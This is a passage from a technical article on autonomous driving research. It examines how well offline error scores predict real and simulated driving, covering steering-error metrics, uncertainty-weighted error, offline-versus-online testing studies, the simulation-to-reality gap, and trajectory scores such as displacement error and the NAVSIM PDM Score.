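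Even so, thresholded relative error was useful for choosing between models. Codevilla and colleagues varied six training choices, such as the amount of data, one at a time and compared the resulting models in two towns. The model with the lowest thresholded relative error drove best in 10 of the 12 comparisons. The model with the lowest MSE drove best in six, and picking at random would identify the best driver in about five.

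It is odd that MAE predicts driving better than MSE, since squaring emphasises the kind of large error that made one model crash. One possible reason is that a model can start a turn half a second after the expert and still take it well. The delay causes a large error on a few frames, and squaring gives those frames most of the weight.

The failure of speed weighting is also surprising, because in the bicycle model the speed-weighted error is proportional to the error in the car's turning rate, and the cumulative version is proportional to the heading error that builds up over T steps. Both should reflect the car's movement more closely than a plain average does. But the expert in this study drove at 35 km/h on straight roads and slowed down for turns, which is where the crashing model failed. Weighting by speed therefore mostly reduced the weight of errors in turns. An error in a turn taken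 at half speed counts half as much as the same error on a straight road. Recordings that mix town streets with highways could give a different result.

The cumulative version adds up errors on images from the expert's path, so it counts a steady pull in full even if the model would steer against it once the car had drifted. Model A in the earlier example has such a pull and would score badly even though it stays in a highway lane.

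### Recordings that leave the ideal path

Changing the recordings improved the correlation more than changing the formula did. The correlation for MSE rose from 0.39 to 0.54 when the recorded drives included random disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when the test images came from three cameras, one facing forward and two turned 30° to the sides.

The example of Models A and B suggests why. Model B, which steers the wrong way when it is off centre, had the lower MSE on recordings in which the car's position varied by 20 centimetres around the centre. The ranking switches when the variation reaches about 33 centimetres, and at 60 centimetres Model B's MSE rises to 13 while Model A's stays at 4. Views away from the ideal path show how a model would respond to its own mistakes.

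Codevilla and colleagues found that training with side cameras made surprisingly little difference, so the cameras were useful in this study mainly for testing. However, most existing recordings have neither suitable side views nor disturbances.

### Which models enter the calculation

All these coefficients exclude the half of the results with the worst offline scores. This is reasonable because networks that have barely begun training predict and drive badly, and can be rejected without a refined score. Including many of them can produce a strong correlation that doesn't help in choosing between serious candidates.

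Across the 15 different models in the study's table, the correlation between MSE and success rate in the training town works out at −0.60. Two of the models had trained on an hour of data or less. Without them, the correlation is +0.71, so among the remaining 13 models a *higher* error went with better driving. Two poor models can therefore account for the whole of an apparently sensible relationship, though the other 13 are too small and hand-picked a group to show that error is good for driving.

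Dropping the worst half also narrows the range of models, which usually lowers a correlation. The half that is dropped depends on which score is used to rank the models, so the 0.39 for MSE and the 0.61 for MAE describe partly different sets of models.

### Longer routes and uncertainty

Seven years later, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise under harder conditions. Their 36 simulated routes averaged 1.5 kilometres, and the models controlled speed as well as steering. The main result was the driving score, which for N routes is

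$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i P_i$$

where R is the share of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision or rule violation. A car that covers 95% of a route without a violation scores 0.95 for it, although it would count as a failure in a success rate.

Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a system that combines a camera with a laser scanner. The variants differed in which network processed the images, whether they used the laser scanner, how long the team trained them, and how much of the network the team switched off at random during the drive.

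The earlier scores did much worse here, with a correlation with driving score of 0.56 for thresholded relative error and only 0.22 for quantised classification error. Aich and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the original test. Steering error also doesn't measure whether a car brakes for a red light, which matters once the model controls the speed. The threshold σ may also have contributed. They set it to 0.5, and if steering runs from −1 to 1, as it normally does in CARLA, everything short of half lock counts as "straight".

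Their own proposal, the uncertainty-weighted error, gives more weight to frames on which the model is unsure:

1. Run the model K times on the same frame, each time with a different random part of the network switched off (a technique called dropout).
2. Calculate the variance u of the K outputs. A large variance suggests that the model has not learned this kind of frame well.
3. Multiply the model's error on the frame by u raised to a power γ, and average over all frames.
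4. Repeat this for several kinds of error and add up the results, each with its own weight β.

As a formula, with ℓ standing for the kind of error:

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t}\beta_t\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\gamma}\,\ell_t(a_i,\hat a_i)$$

The authors found that MAE and MSE were enough as the kinds of error to combine.

Suppose a recording has nine easy frames with a variance of 0.01 and one hard frame with a variance of 1. One model is wrong by 0.02 on every frame, and another is wrong by 0.01 on the easy frames and 0.11 on the hard one. Both have an MAE of 0.02, but with γ = 1 the second model's weighted MAE is about five times the first's.

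The uncertainty-weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with driving score, compared with about 0.61 for the best earlier metric. When Aich and colleagues replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement measures the uncertainty, the correlation rose to 0.80. An ensemble takes more computation, particularly with large models.

### Did the new score have an unfair advantage?

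The paper calls the weights β "optimized" but does not give their values or explain what they were optimised for. It also reports no test of the finished score on separate models. If the team chose the weights to maximise the correlation across the same 82 models, 0.69 partly measures how well the formula fits those models, and the correlation would probably be lower on a new set.

The inflation may be small. Multiplying a score by a constant doesn't change its correlation, so with two kinds of error only the ratio of their weights matters, which leaves two adjustable numbers, the ratio and γ, for 82 data points. But many of the 82 models are the same network at different stages or with different amounts of dropout, so they provide fewer than 82 independent tests. Even 82 independent models would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.79 around a correlation of 0.69. The lead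 over the older scores is therefore plausible but uncertain.

Dropout raises another concern because the study uses it both to make models drive worse, by switching off more of the network while it drives, and to measure uncertainty for the score. Aich and colleagues say these uses are separate, and one of their checks supports this. They applied the uncertainty weights u from a single model to all the others. The correlation was 0.67 with weights from a briefly trained model and 0.73 with weights from a fully trained one, so the score does not depend on each model's own uncertainty. However, this check does not test β.

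It also suggests a simpler method, which is to use fixed weights. If they work as well as individual ones, much of the benefit comes from identifying hard frames. Fixed weights would also avoid a weakness of the original formula, which gives little weight to a model's confident errors.

### Scoring the path instead of the steering

In 2026, Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues fed a model's predicted steering, throttle and brake commands into a simple vehicle model such as the bicycle model, did the same with the recorded commands, and measured the distance between the two resulting paths. They then compared how well this path error and ordinary control errors predicted success rate, using versions of a camera-based model called CIL++ in CARLA.

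Path error correlated better with success rate than errors in the individual commands did. Its correlation was comparable to or higher than that of steering error alone, so the gain over steering error may be small. Steering error alone had been a better predictor than steering and acceleration errors combined. All the correlations were weaker on data with several lanes, highway entries and crossroads than on data from a small single-lane town.

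The improvement makes sense because alternating errors cancel in a path calculation. The cumulative speed-weighted error also lets them cancel, but it only measures heading error, while the vehicle model also converts heading into position and accounts for changes in speed. But the images still come from the recorded drive, so path error contains no more information than MSE about how the steering model would respond to its own drift.

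### Tests with real vehicles

The main limitation of all these correlations is that they come from simulation. Aich and colleagues also tested models on two small robot vehicles. Indoors, a vehicle faced traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, and the uncertainty-weighted error in steering and throttle correlated best with all five driving results. Outdoors, a converted radio-controlled car drove a route with five turns and three pedestrian crossings. There the weighted error best predicted success rate, but the plain MAE of steering and throttle predicted driving score better.

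Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, used a full-size Lexus on narrow gravel roads from the Estonian round of the World Rally Championship. Their networks controlled the steering, the speed was 80% of a human driver's, and a safety driver took over when the car seemed in danger. The driving result was the distance per intervention. Besides MAE, they calculated how abruptly the predicted steering P changes from one frame to the next:

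$$W = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\Delta P_i}{\Delta t}\right)^2}$$

This roughness score correlated with real driving as well as MAE did, although it does not use the human driver's steering. Tampuu and colleagues noticed on the road that jerky steering often came just before an intervention. Rapid jitter barely moves a car, but a model that steers differently for nearly identical images probably cannot handle the situation reliably.

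The real-road results are based on few interventions. Two of the camera models covered about 8.4 kilometres each, one with two interventions and the other with four, so the twofold difference in their distance per intervention comes from just two extra interventions. The season also affected results. Models that used the laser scanner fell from about 4,000 metres per intervention to between 226 and 425 metres on snow. Tampuu and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem and calculated each offline score on recordings from the same season as the road test.

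A comparison by comma, the company behind openpilot, shows how far ranking models by their error on recorded driving can mislead. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained one steering model on recordings alone and two in simulators, where the models' steering changed the images they received next. One simulator warped real images, as NVIDIA's does, and the other generated video with a neural network. The researchers tested the models' driving in a third simulator, starting the car with small offsets.

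| Training | MAE of predicted trajectory on recordings | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Warped images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Generated video | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The model with the lowest error failed most of the tests. The other two, with errors 2% and 9% higher, passed nearly all of them, and comma released both to openpilot users. Three models are too few for a useful correlation, but the cause is fairly clear. Only the other two were trained in simulators, where they had to recover from their own mistakes.

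### What a correlation says about one model

A correlation between error scores and driving results describes a group of models, but it can be converted into predictions about individual models. If the scores and results follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation determines how much knowing a model's score narrows the range of its likely driving results. It also determines the probability that, of two randomly chosen models, the one with the better score drives better.

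| Score | Correlation | Spread of driving results that remains | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Quantised error, Aich and colleagues | 0.22 | 98% | 57% |
| MSE, Codevilla and colleagues | 0.39 | 92% | 63% |
| Quantised error, Codevilla and colleagues | 0.65 | 76% | 73% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error | 0.69 | 72% | 74% |
| MSE with three cameras | 0.77 | 64% | 78% |
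| Uncertainty-weighted error, ensemble | 0.80 | 60% | 80% |

If success rates in a group of models have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, knowing a model's MSE reduces the uncertainty about its success rate to about 18 points, and knowing its most predictive score in the table reduces it to 12. These scores are useful for choosing which models to give a driving test, but they are little help in judging whether a particular model is fit to drive.

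The true relationships may be somewhat stronger than these figures, because chance affects the driving results and this kind of noise lowers a correlation. With 25 trips per test, a success rate has a standard error of up to about 10 percentage points.

A correlation can also be perfect in a group where every model is dangerous, because it does not depend on how good the models are overall. In the new town, the best model in Codevilla and colleagues' table completed 14 of 25 trips, so even a score that always identified the best driver would have selected one that failed 44% of the time. Even a model that completed all 25 trips could have a true failure rate as high as about one trip in nine, at 95% confidence.

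How well offline error predicts driving also depends on how a study measures driving. In Codevilla and colleagues' data, the average share of the distance covered and the distance between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44, so models that covered more of the distance did not necessarily go farther between infractions. The test software can also distort the result. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that in some scenarios of Bench2Drive, a popular benchmark in CARLA, the benchmark's default controller replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames. An offline score that correlates with such results partly predicts the controller's behaviour.

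The relationship between error and driving also changes when developers work to lower the error. A correlation across models that differ in many ways does not imply that lowering one model's error will improve its driving. When Gao and colleagues trained a version of their openpilot-based model for longer on recordings, it had the lowest displacement error of the related versions, but it also added the most runs that scored zero through the car's own fault.

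*AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven drone navigation models in simulated copies of real places. In places familiar from training, the model with the lowest displacement error reached its goal in 21% of flights, while the model with the highest error did so in 50%. The results also suggest that average error leaves out whether a predicted path errs towards an obstacle or away from it. Across 180 encounters with obstacles, the drone hit the obstacle in 37% of cases where the predicted path passed closer to it than the expert's path, and in 13% where it passed further away. The average final error was nearly the same in both groups, at 8.4 and 8.8 centimetres respectively.

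## If a model passes an offline test, will the car behave safely?

A correlation helps a developer rank models, but releasing one requires a pass-or-fail decision. A model passes an offline test if its average error on a recording stays below a limit, and an online test if the car stays close enough to the lane centre. When both tests cover the same scenario, the offline result can be wrong in two ways. It can be a missed violation, where the model passes but the car strays too far from the lane centre, or a false alarm, where the model fails but the car drives acceptably.

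### Three steering models in a simulator

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) counted both kinds of mistake for two steering regressors in 50 simulated scenarios. The fuller study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), used 90 scenarios and three models, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The models came from a public competition run by the education company Udacity and had learned from real dashboard video.

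The scenarios ran in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Each set 32 properties, such as the shape of the road, the weather and the car's speed, and the 90 scenarios together covered every permitted pair of values. For the offline test, the simulator generated images from a drive along the road, with the correct steering angle for each image, and the team calculated the model's MAE. For the online test, the model steered the simulated car. Including later experiments, the team ran more than 700 scenarios in about 350 hours, or about half an hour each.

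The team called a drive unsafe if the car strayed more than about one metre from the lane centre, a limit based on expert judgement. For offline tests, the limit was an MAE of 2.5°.

| Model | Both tests passed | Missed violation | False alarm | Both tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |
| Total | 44 | 150 | 2 | 74 |

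When the offline test is wrong, it has almost always passed a model that drives unsafely. Of the 76 offline failures, 74 corresponded to unsafe drives, and in the other two the car was just inside the limit when a short road ended. But 150 of the 194 offline passes also corresponded to unsafe drives. The earlier study showed the same pattern, with no false alarms and 39 unsafe drives among 52 offline passes.

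Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed violations to small errors that add up while the model drives. In one scenario, the error was below 1° on every recorded image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. This is plausible if the angle refers to the front wheels, because in the bicycle model a constant error of 1° then moves the example car 1.5 metres sideways within 22 metres of travel.

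The two results are less closely linked than the 74 out of 76 suggests, because most drives were unsafe whether or not they passed offline. Across all 270 drives, 83% broke the distance limit, compared with 97% of those that failed offline and 77% of those that passed. The rate was high partly because the models learned from sunny real-world video but drove in simulated snow, rain and fog.

### Is 2.5° the right limit?

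Ul Haq and colleagues meant the two limits to match. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a driver who needs 2.7 seconds to react, and calculated that an error of 2.5° would take the car one metre off centre in that time. The car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, which does put it about one metre to the side if it heads off in a straight line at 2.5°.

But a steering error curves the car's path. In the bicycle model, a constant error of 2.5° at the front wheels moves the example car 4.1 metres sideways over the same distance. An error of 0.6° is enough to move it one metre, so the 2.5° limit is about four times too lax if it refers to the front wheels. If it refers to the steering wheel, moving the car one metre takes about 9°, so the limit is nearly four times too strict. Ul Haq and colleagues found no explicit statement of the unit in the Udacity data and adopted another team's interpretation,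 in which the full scale is 25°.

If the limit is too lax, that explains some of the missed violations. The team reports that halving the limit changed the counts but not the conclusion. A stricter limit also turns some correct passes into false alarms.

### When do the two tests agree?

Offline tests would still save time if developers knew in which scenarios to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such scenarios in three steps:

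1. They used the 90 scenarios to find the properties that best separated agreement from disagreement, between two and six for each model.
2. They ran more scenarios that varied those properties, and a rule-learning program turned the results into rules such as "if the road is curved, the tests disagree".
3. For each rule, they kept running matching scenarios until they knew its accuracy to within about 10 percentage points.

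The best rule for agreement applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with pavement alongside. It seemed to be right 90% of the time after the second step, but the extra scenarios in the third step reduced this to 71%. No other rule did better than 61%. The rules also differed between models, so a developer could not apply them to a new model.

Disagreement between the offline and online tests was easier to predict. On curved roads, Autumn's results on the two tests differed in about 95% of scenarios. Nearly all disagreements in the study were violations that the offline test missed, so Autumn probably strayed too far on almost every curved road while its average prediction error stayed acceptable.

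### What each mistake costs

Suppose a developer uses the offline test to decide which scenarios to drive in the simulator. An online test takes half an hour, as in the study. The other two figures are invented. A missed violation adds 40 hours when it turns up later on a test track, and a false alarm adds four hours of searching for a fault that doesn't matter.

| | Car drives acceptably | Car strays too far |
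|---|---|---|
| Offline pass, online test skipped | 44 cases: saves 0.5 hours each | 150 cases: saves 0.5 hours each, then costs 40 |
| Offline failure, repair without online test | 2 cases: saves 0.5 hours each, then costs 4 | 74 cases: saves 0.5 hours each |

Skipping the online test after every offline pass saves 97 hours but loses 6,000. It would save time overall only if fewer than one in 80 offline passes missed a violation, and in this study more than three in four did. Skipping the online test after every offline failure saves 38 hours and loses eight. Offline tests were therefore useful here for rejecting models early, but every model that passed still needed a driving test. The figure of 40 hours per missed violation also assumes that the fault appears on a test track. If it first appears in traffic, someone may get hurt.

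### A replication with a different result

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the comparison and found that the two tests mostly agreed. They had two main objections to the original method. It averaged the error over the whole scenario, so a long stretch of good driving could hide the few seconds that mattered. It also took the correct steering angles from a car on the ideal path, even though the model had strayed from that path and was seeing different images.

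The replication ran versions of Autumn and Chauffeur on the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale radio-controlled car, and on a simulated copy of it. Both drove an 11-metre indoor track. To make the models fail, the researchers altered the camera images, such as by adding fog or blur. They scored only the three seconds before the car left the track. For each image in that window, they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering angle for that image as the correct answer. The error limit was again 0.1 on the normalised scale.

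| Test | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, error averaged over the whole drive | 20 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Simulator, last three seconds | 2 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Physical car, last three seconds | 2 of 36 | 9 of 36 |

Averaging the error over the whole drive missed many failures and raised no false alarms, as before. The new method caught nearly all of those missed failures. A large error usually comes before a failure, but averaging over a long period hides it.

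However, this method cannot replace a driving test. The researchers could pick the right three seconds only because the model had already driven and failed, and the images came from that drive. A developer who has only a recording could report the worst three-second average instead of the overall average. That would catch brief, large errors on the human driver's path, but it wouldn't show how the model steers after leaving that path.

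The false alarms on the physical car came partly from differences in driving style. In one case, the model began a left turn a few frames before the human driver did. In another, it turned fully to the right where the driver had steered about 10°. The rate of nine in 36 is uncertain because the 18 failure-free cases for each model came from a single lap.

Even so, a false-alarm rate like that matters for a model that rarely fails. Suppose one scenario in 100 is unsafe, and the test catches 34 of every 36 unsafe scenarios but raises a false alarm in a quarter of safe ones. In 1,000 scenarios, it would flag about nine of the ten unsafe ones and about 250 safe ones, so only one alarm in 27 would be real. Rejecting a model after every offline failure made sense when 83% of drives were unsafe, but it would be wasteful here.

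False alarms can also be common when other software processes a network's output before it reaches the wheels. *MoDitector* (2025) reports that adding moderate random noise to the outputs of a driving system's perception, prediction and planning modules made the whole system fail in at most 17% of runs. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out.

### From the simulator to a physical car

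Most online tests take place in simulators, so their results can be wrong too. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator doesn't expose a failure that happens in reality, from false alarms, when a simulated failure doesn't occur in reality.

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the physical Donkey Car with its simulated copy. The researchers trained three steering regressors separately for each environment and ran 642 one-lap tests, half simulated and half physical. In ordinary conditions, the distributions of steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the cars' positions on the track differed significantly. The physical car steered less smoothly, which the researchers attribute to noisier images and to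 delays between a command and the movement of the wheels. Two cars can also steer by the same amounts at different moments and so follow different paths.

The researchers graded each test with altered images by how badly the car failed and how early in the lap. They compared 285 pairs of tests, each with one run in the simulator and one on the physical track. The grades matched in 58% of pairs, were worse on the physical track in 27%, and were worse in the simulator in 15%. But in 36 pairs with images designed to mislead the model, the grade was worse in the simulator in 16 and worse on the physical track in none.

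The models passed 86 tests with altered images in the simulator but failed 25 of them on the physical track. To find such failures without repeating every test, Stocco and colleagues used the model uncertainty they had measured during the simulated drives with dropout, which Aich and colleagues later used in their offline score. Repeating only the 42 tests with above-median uncertainty would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The other four were among the 44 tests left out, or about one in 11. Uncertainty can therefore help decide which tests to run first, but it doesn't justify skipping the rest.

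Another gap is that driving a scaled car does not by itself show that results transfer to full-size vehicles, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out.

### A full-size car on a public street

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested a Volkswagen Passat on a street with parked cars and no lane markings. A network based on DAVE-2 steered at 20 km/h while software altered the live camera images with effects such as rain, blur and pixelation, at up to five strengths. The researchers had already applied the same effects to a recording. Their offline score was the MSE between the model's outputs on altered and unaltered images, so it measured how much an effect changed the model's steering but did not compare that steering with a human driver's.

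Across the combinations of effect and strength, this score had a rank correlation of 0.56 with failure on the street, but it could still be badly wrong in individual cases. The MSE values below are averages over all five strengths, and the third column expresses them as a typical change in steering wheel angle, in degrees.

| Effect | Average MSE (square radians) | Typical change | Drive at full strength |
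|---|---|---|---|
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 51° | completed |
| Edge outlines | 0.65 | 46° | completed |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | 18° | steered too far after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 18° | collided after 96% of the route |

The high-pass filter, which removes broad areas of light and dark and leaves fine detail, changed the steering by nearly the same amount at every strength, but the car completed the route at the second-highest strength and collided at the highest. This difference also suggests some caution about the individual results, since most combinations appear to have been driven only once, and another drive might have ended differently.

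The researchers also report that none of the five combinations with the highest offline scores were among the five with the highest failure rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems because each combination was driven only once, so its failure rate is either zero or 100%, and around 30 camera combinations tie for the highest rate.

The same car also drove with a system that detects obstacles with a laser scanner and plans a path around them. When the researchers thinned out the scanner's data, the system lost about a quarter of its detections on the recording, yet it completed the route at every strength of thinning. With sudden random errors in the data, it lost less than 4% of its detections but failed at all three strengths. The researchers noticed that detected vehicles briefly vanished and reappeared during real drives. The average share of detections over a whole recording is a poor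 guide to whether one will go missing at a critical moment.

### A passed driving test has limits too

A driving test covers only the conditions it is run in. In ordinary weather, the Passat's original steering model completed all three drives along the full route. On wet ground, with mud or raindrops on the windscreen, or in low sun, it completed one of 12 drives. A second version, which Lambertenghi and colleagues had also trained on altered images, completed all 12. Both versions would have passed a test run only in ordinary weather.

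Testing in fog or at night may not be enough either if the conditions stay constant throughout a drive. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) describes a steering model that completed simulated laps in both when the disturbance stayed at one strength for the whole lap. A mathematical search then varied the strength along the road and found patterns that made the model steer out of its permitted corridor. Real fog is often patchy, so tests in constant fog may miss this kind of failure.

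### What offline tests are good for

Offline tests take so few resources that developers can run them after every change to a model. They can expose a badly trained network before anyone puts it in a car. A large error is worth investigating even if it turns out to be a false alarm, and the error during the worst few seconds is more informative than the average error. Ul Haq and colleagues say that offline testing should be sufficient for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs do not steer the car.

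Offline tests can also make it much quicker to find the cause of a failure. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recorded the messages between a driving system's modules during simulated drives and used them to rebuild the inputs to its planner. Running the planner alone on these inputs detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. Once a developer changes the planner, though, the inputs are valid only until it makes a different decision, because the car would then be somewhere else, so checking the repair requires another drive.

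## Do scores for planned trajectories predict driving better?

Researchers have usually scored a planned trajectory by its displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and those the human driver reached. This error is in metres, so it describes the car's movement more directly than a steering error in degrees. But it compares the plan only with the human's path, not with other cars or the edge of the road. Newer methods simulate the plan and check whether the car would hit something or leave the road.

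### Displacement error

For a plan with T positions p̂ and a human driver who reached the positions p at the same times, the two usual scores are

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_T - p_T\rVert$$

ADE is the average displacement error, which many papers call L2 error, and FDE is the final displacement error. Both depend on how far ahead the plan reaches, because errors usually grow with time. Bench2Drive averages the error over two seconds, as *iPad* (2025) describes, while other benchmarks use up to eight seconds.

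Suppose a human driver passes a row of cars parked on the right with 0.8 metres to spare. Here are three hypothetical plans for the same four seconds of driving.

| Plan | Offset from the human after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s | ADE | FDE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift left | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 m | 0.625 m | 1.0 m | 1.8 m to spare |
| Drift right | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0 m | 0.625 m | 1.0 m | hits a parked car |
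| Change lane | 0.5, 1.5, 3.0, 3.5 m | 2.125 m | 3.5 m | drives on in an empty lane |

The plan that drifts left and the plan that hits a parked car have the same displacement error. The safe lane change has more than three times that error because the human driver happened to stay in the lane.

### A good score without seeing the road

For years, the standard data for displacement error came from nuScenes, a public collection of real drives designed for testing object detection. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network, AD-MLP, the car's past positions and speed but no camera or laser-scanner data, so it had no information about the road, traffic lights or other cars. It still performed about as well as planners that used sensor data, and it reduced the average displacement error by about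 20%.

This works because cars usually keep moving as they already were. About 75% of nuScenes scenarios involve simple straight driving, according to *NAVSIM* (2024). *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reproduced the result with its own network and found that the car's own speed and motion dominate scores on nuScenes, so a planner can score well by relying on them.

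One reply is that comparing plans with recordings can be useful, but nuScenes is too easy. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) takes this view and attributes the problem to the choice of test data and metrics. Some evidence from busier roads supports it. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 15 Beijing intersections in CARLA, filled them with recorded traffic, and tested five planners both on recordings and in live simulated driving.

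| Planner | Average displacement error | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP (no cameras) | 8.36 m | 1% | 29 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 78 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61 |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62 |

On these roads, the planner without cameras had by far the highest error and drove worst. But of the three planners with errors of about a metre, UniAD had the highest error and drove best. Ranking these planners by displacement error therefore identifies the worst one but not the best, much as ranking by MSE did for steering regressors.

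### Better forecasts, worse driving

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that scores for planned trajectories can be misleading, not just uninformative. They used nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of real driving, which gives planners a perfect map and the exact positions of other vehicles, so perception errors don't affect the results. Its open-loop score combines displacement and heading errors over eight seconds, and its closed-loop score covers collisions, leaving the road, progress and comfort. Both run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

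| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | small network, sees only the route's centre line and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 64 | 72 |
| PDM-Closed | rules: simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
| IDM | rules: follows the centre line and keeps its distance | 38 | 77 |

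Across the six planners, the rank correlation, which compares their order rather than their exact scores, is −0.77, meaning that planners that forecast the human's path better tended to drive worse. Six planners are too few to show that this holds generally, and a later comparison of 83 planners found almost no correlation.

One scenario from the study helps explain the result. IDM took a different lane from the human but stayed on the road, so its open-loop score was low and its closed-loop score was high. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but when it drove, its errors built up until it left the road.

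A planner's open-loop score can also rise because of changes to parts of the plan that never steer the car. The controller in nuPlan uses only the first two seconds of a plan, because a new plan soon replaces it. Dauner and colleagues built a hybrid planner by letting a network adjust only the positions after two seconds in PDM-Closed's plans. The open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92.

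### How the PDM Score works

*NAVSIM* introduced a benchmark of the same name and a score that checks what would happen if the car followed the plan. The Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDM Score, takes its name from the planners above. The program calculates it in four steps:

1. It gives the planner real sensor data from one moment, and the planner returns a four-second trajectory.
2. A standard controller and the kinematic bicycle model drive a simulated car along this trajectory in steps of 0.1 seconds. Other road users follow their recorded paths, and the planner gets no new images.
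3. The program calculates five subscores between 0 and 1.
4. It multiplies two of them, which act as gates, by a weighted average of the other three.

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC, no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Some collisions don't count, such as those that happen while the planner's car is standing still. DAC, drivable area compliance, is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely achieve. TTC, time to collision, is 0 if at any point the car would hit something within a set time if it kept its speed and direction. C, comfort, depends on acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).

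Suppose a plan avoids collisions, stays on the road, keeps a safe distance from other vehicles, is comfortable and makes 80% of the possible progress. It scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it comes too close to the car ahead, it loses the five points for TTC and scores 0.50. If it hits that car, it scores zero. In the earlier example, the plan that drifts left could score close to 1, while the plan that drifts right would score zero.

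NAVSIM also excludes easy scenes, including those where a car could score above 0.8 out of 1 by keeping its speed and direction. On the remaining test scenes, a network that received only the car's motion and the navigation command averaged 65.6 out of 100. Four planners with cameras now outscored it, averaging between 83.4 and 84.0, and human drivers averaged 94.8.

The score can miss steering errors because its second gate concerns the drivable area, not the lane. A plan that drifts into an empty neighbouring lane loses no points directly. The weights can also give very different plans the same score. A car that stands still on a clear road scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, and so does a car that makes full progress but nearly hits someone.

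### Version 2 starts the car off its path

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version with an extended PDM Score. The extended score adds gates for driving in the wrong direction and running a red light, and includes lane keeping and another comfort measure in the average. The weights are now 5 for progress, 5 for time to collision, and 2 each for lane keeping and the two comfort measures. A plan that fails only on lane keeping therefore scores 14/16, or 0.875.

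The new version ignores a violation if the human driver committed it in the same scene, so a planner can cross a line to pass a parked van without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this can also hide real failures, because human drivers make mistakes.

The bigger change is a second stage that tests recovery. For each scene, the team used a 3D reconstruction of the street to create camera images from positions around the one the human reached after four seconds, up to two metres to either side. The planner has to plan again from each of these positions. Positions close to where its first plan ended count most, with a weight of

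$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where d is the distance from that endpoint in metres and σ² is 0.1. Compared with a position exactly at the endpoint, one half a metre away has 29% of the weight, and one a metre away has less than 1%. The program multiplies the results of the two stages, so 0.9 on the original images and 0.6 on the displaced ones give 0.54.

On the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026, the best planner with a learned view of the road, DrivoR, had a lane-keeping subscore of 94.8 on the original images and 56.0 on the displaced ones. Some of the displaced cars start close to a lane line or across it, so the planner did not cause every failure. Poor image quality does not seem to be the main cause of the drop. When Cao and colleagues gave an older planner artificial images from the original viewpoints, its overall score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0, but it fell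 to 44.2 with displaced viewpoints.

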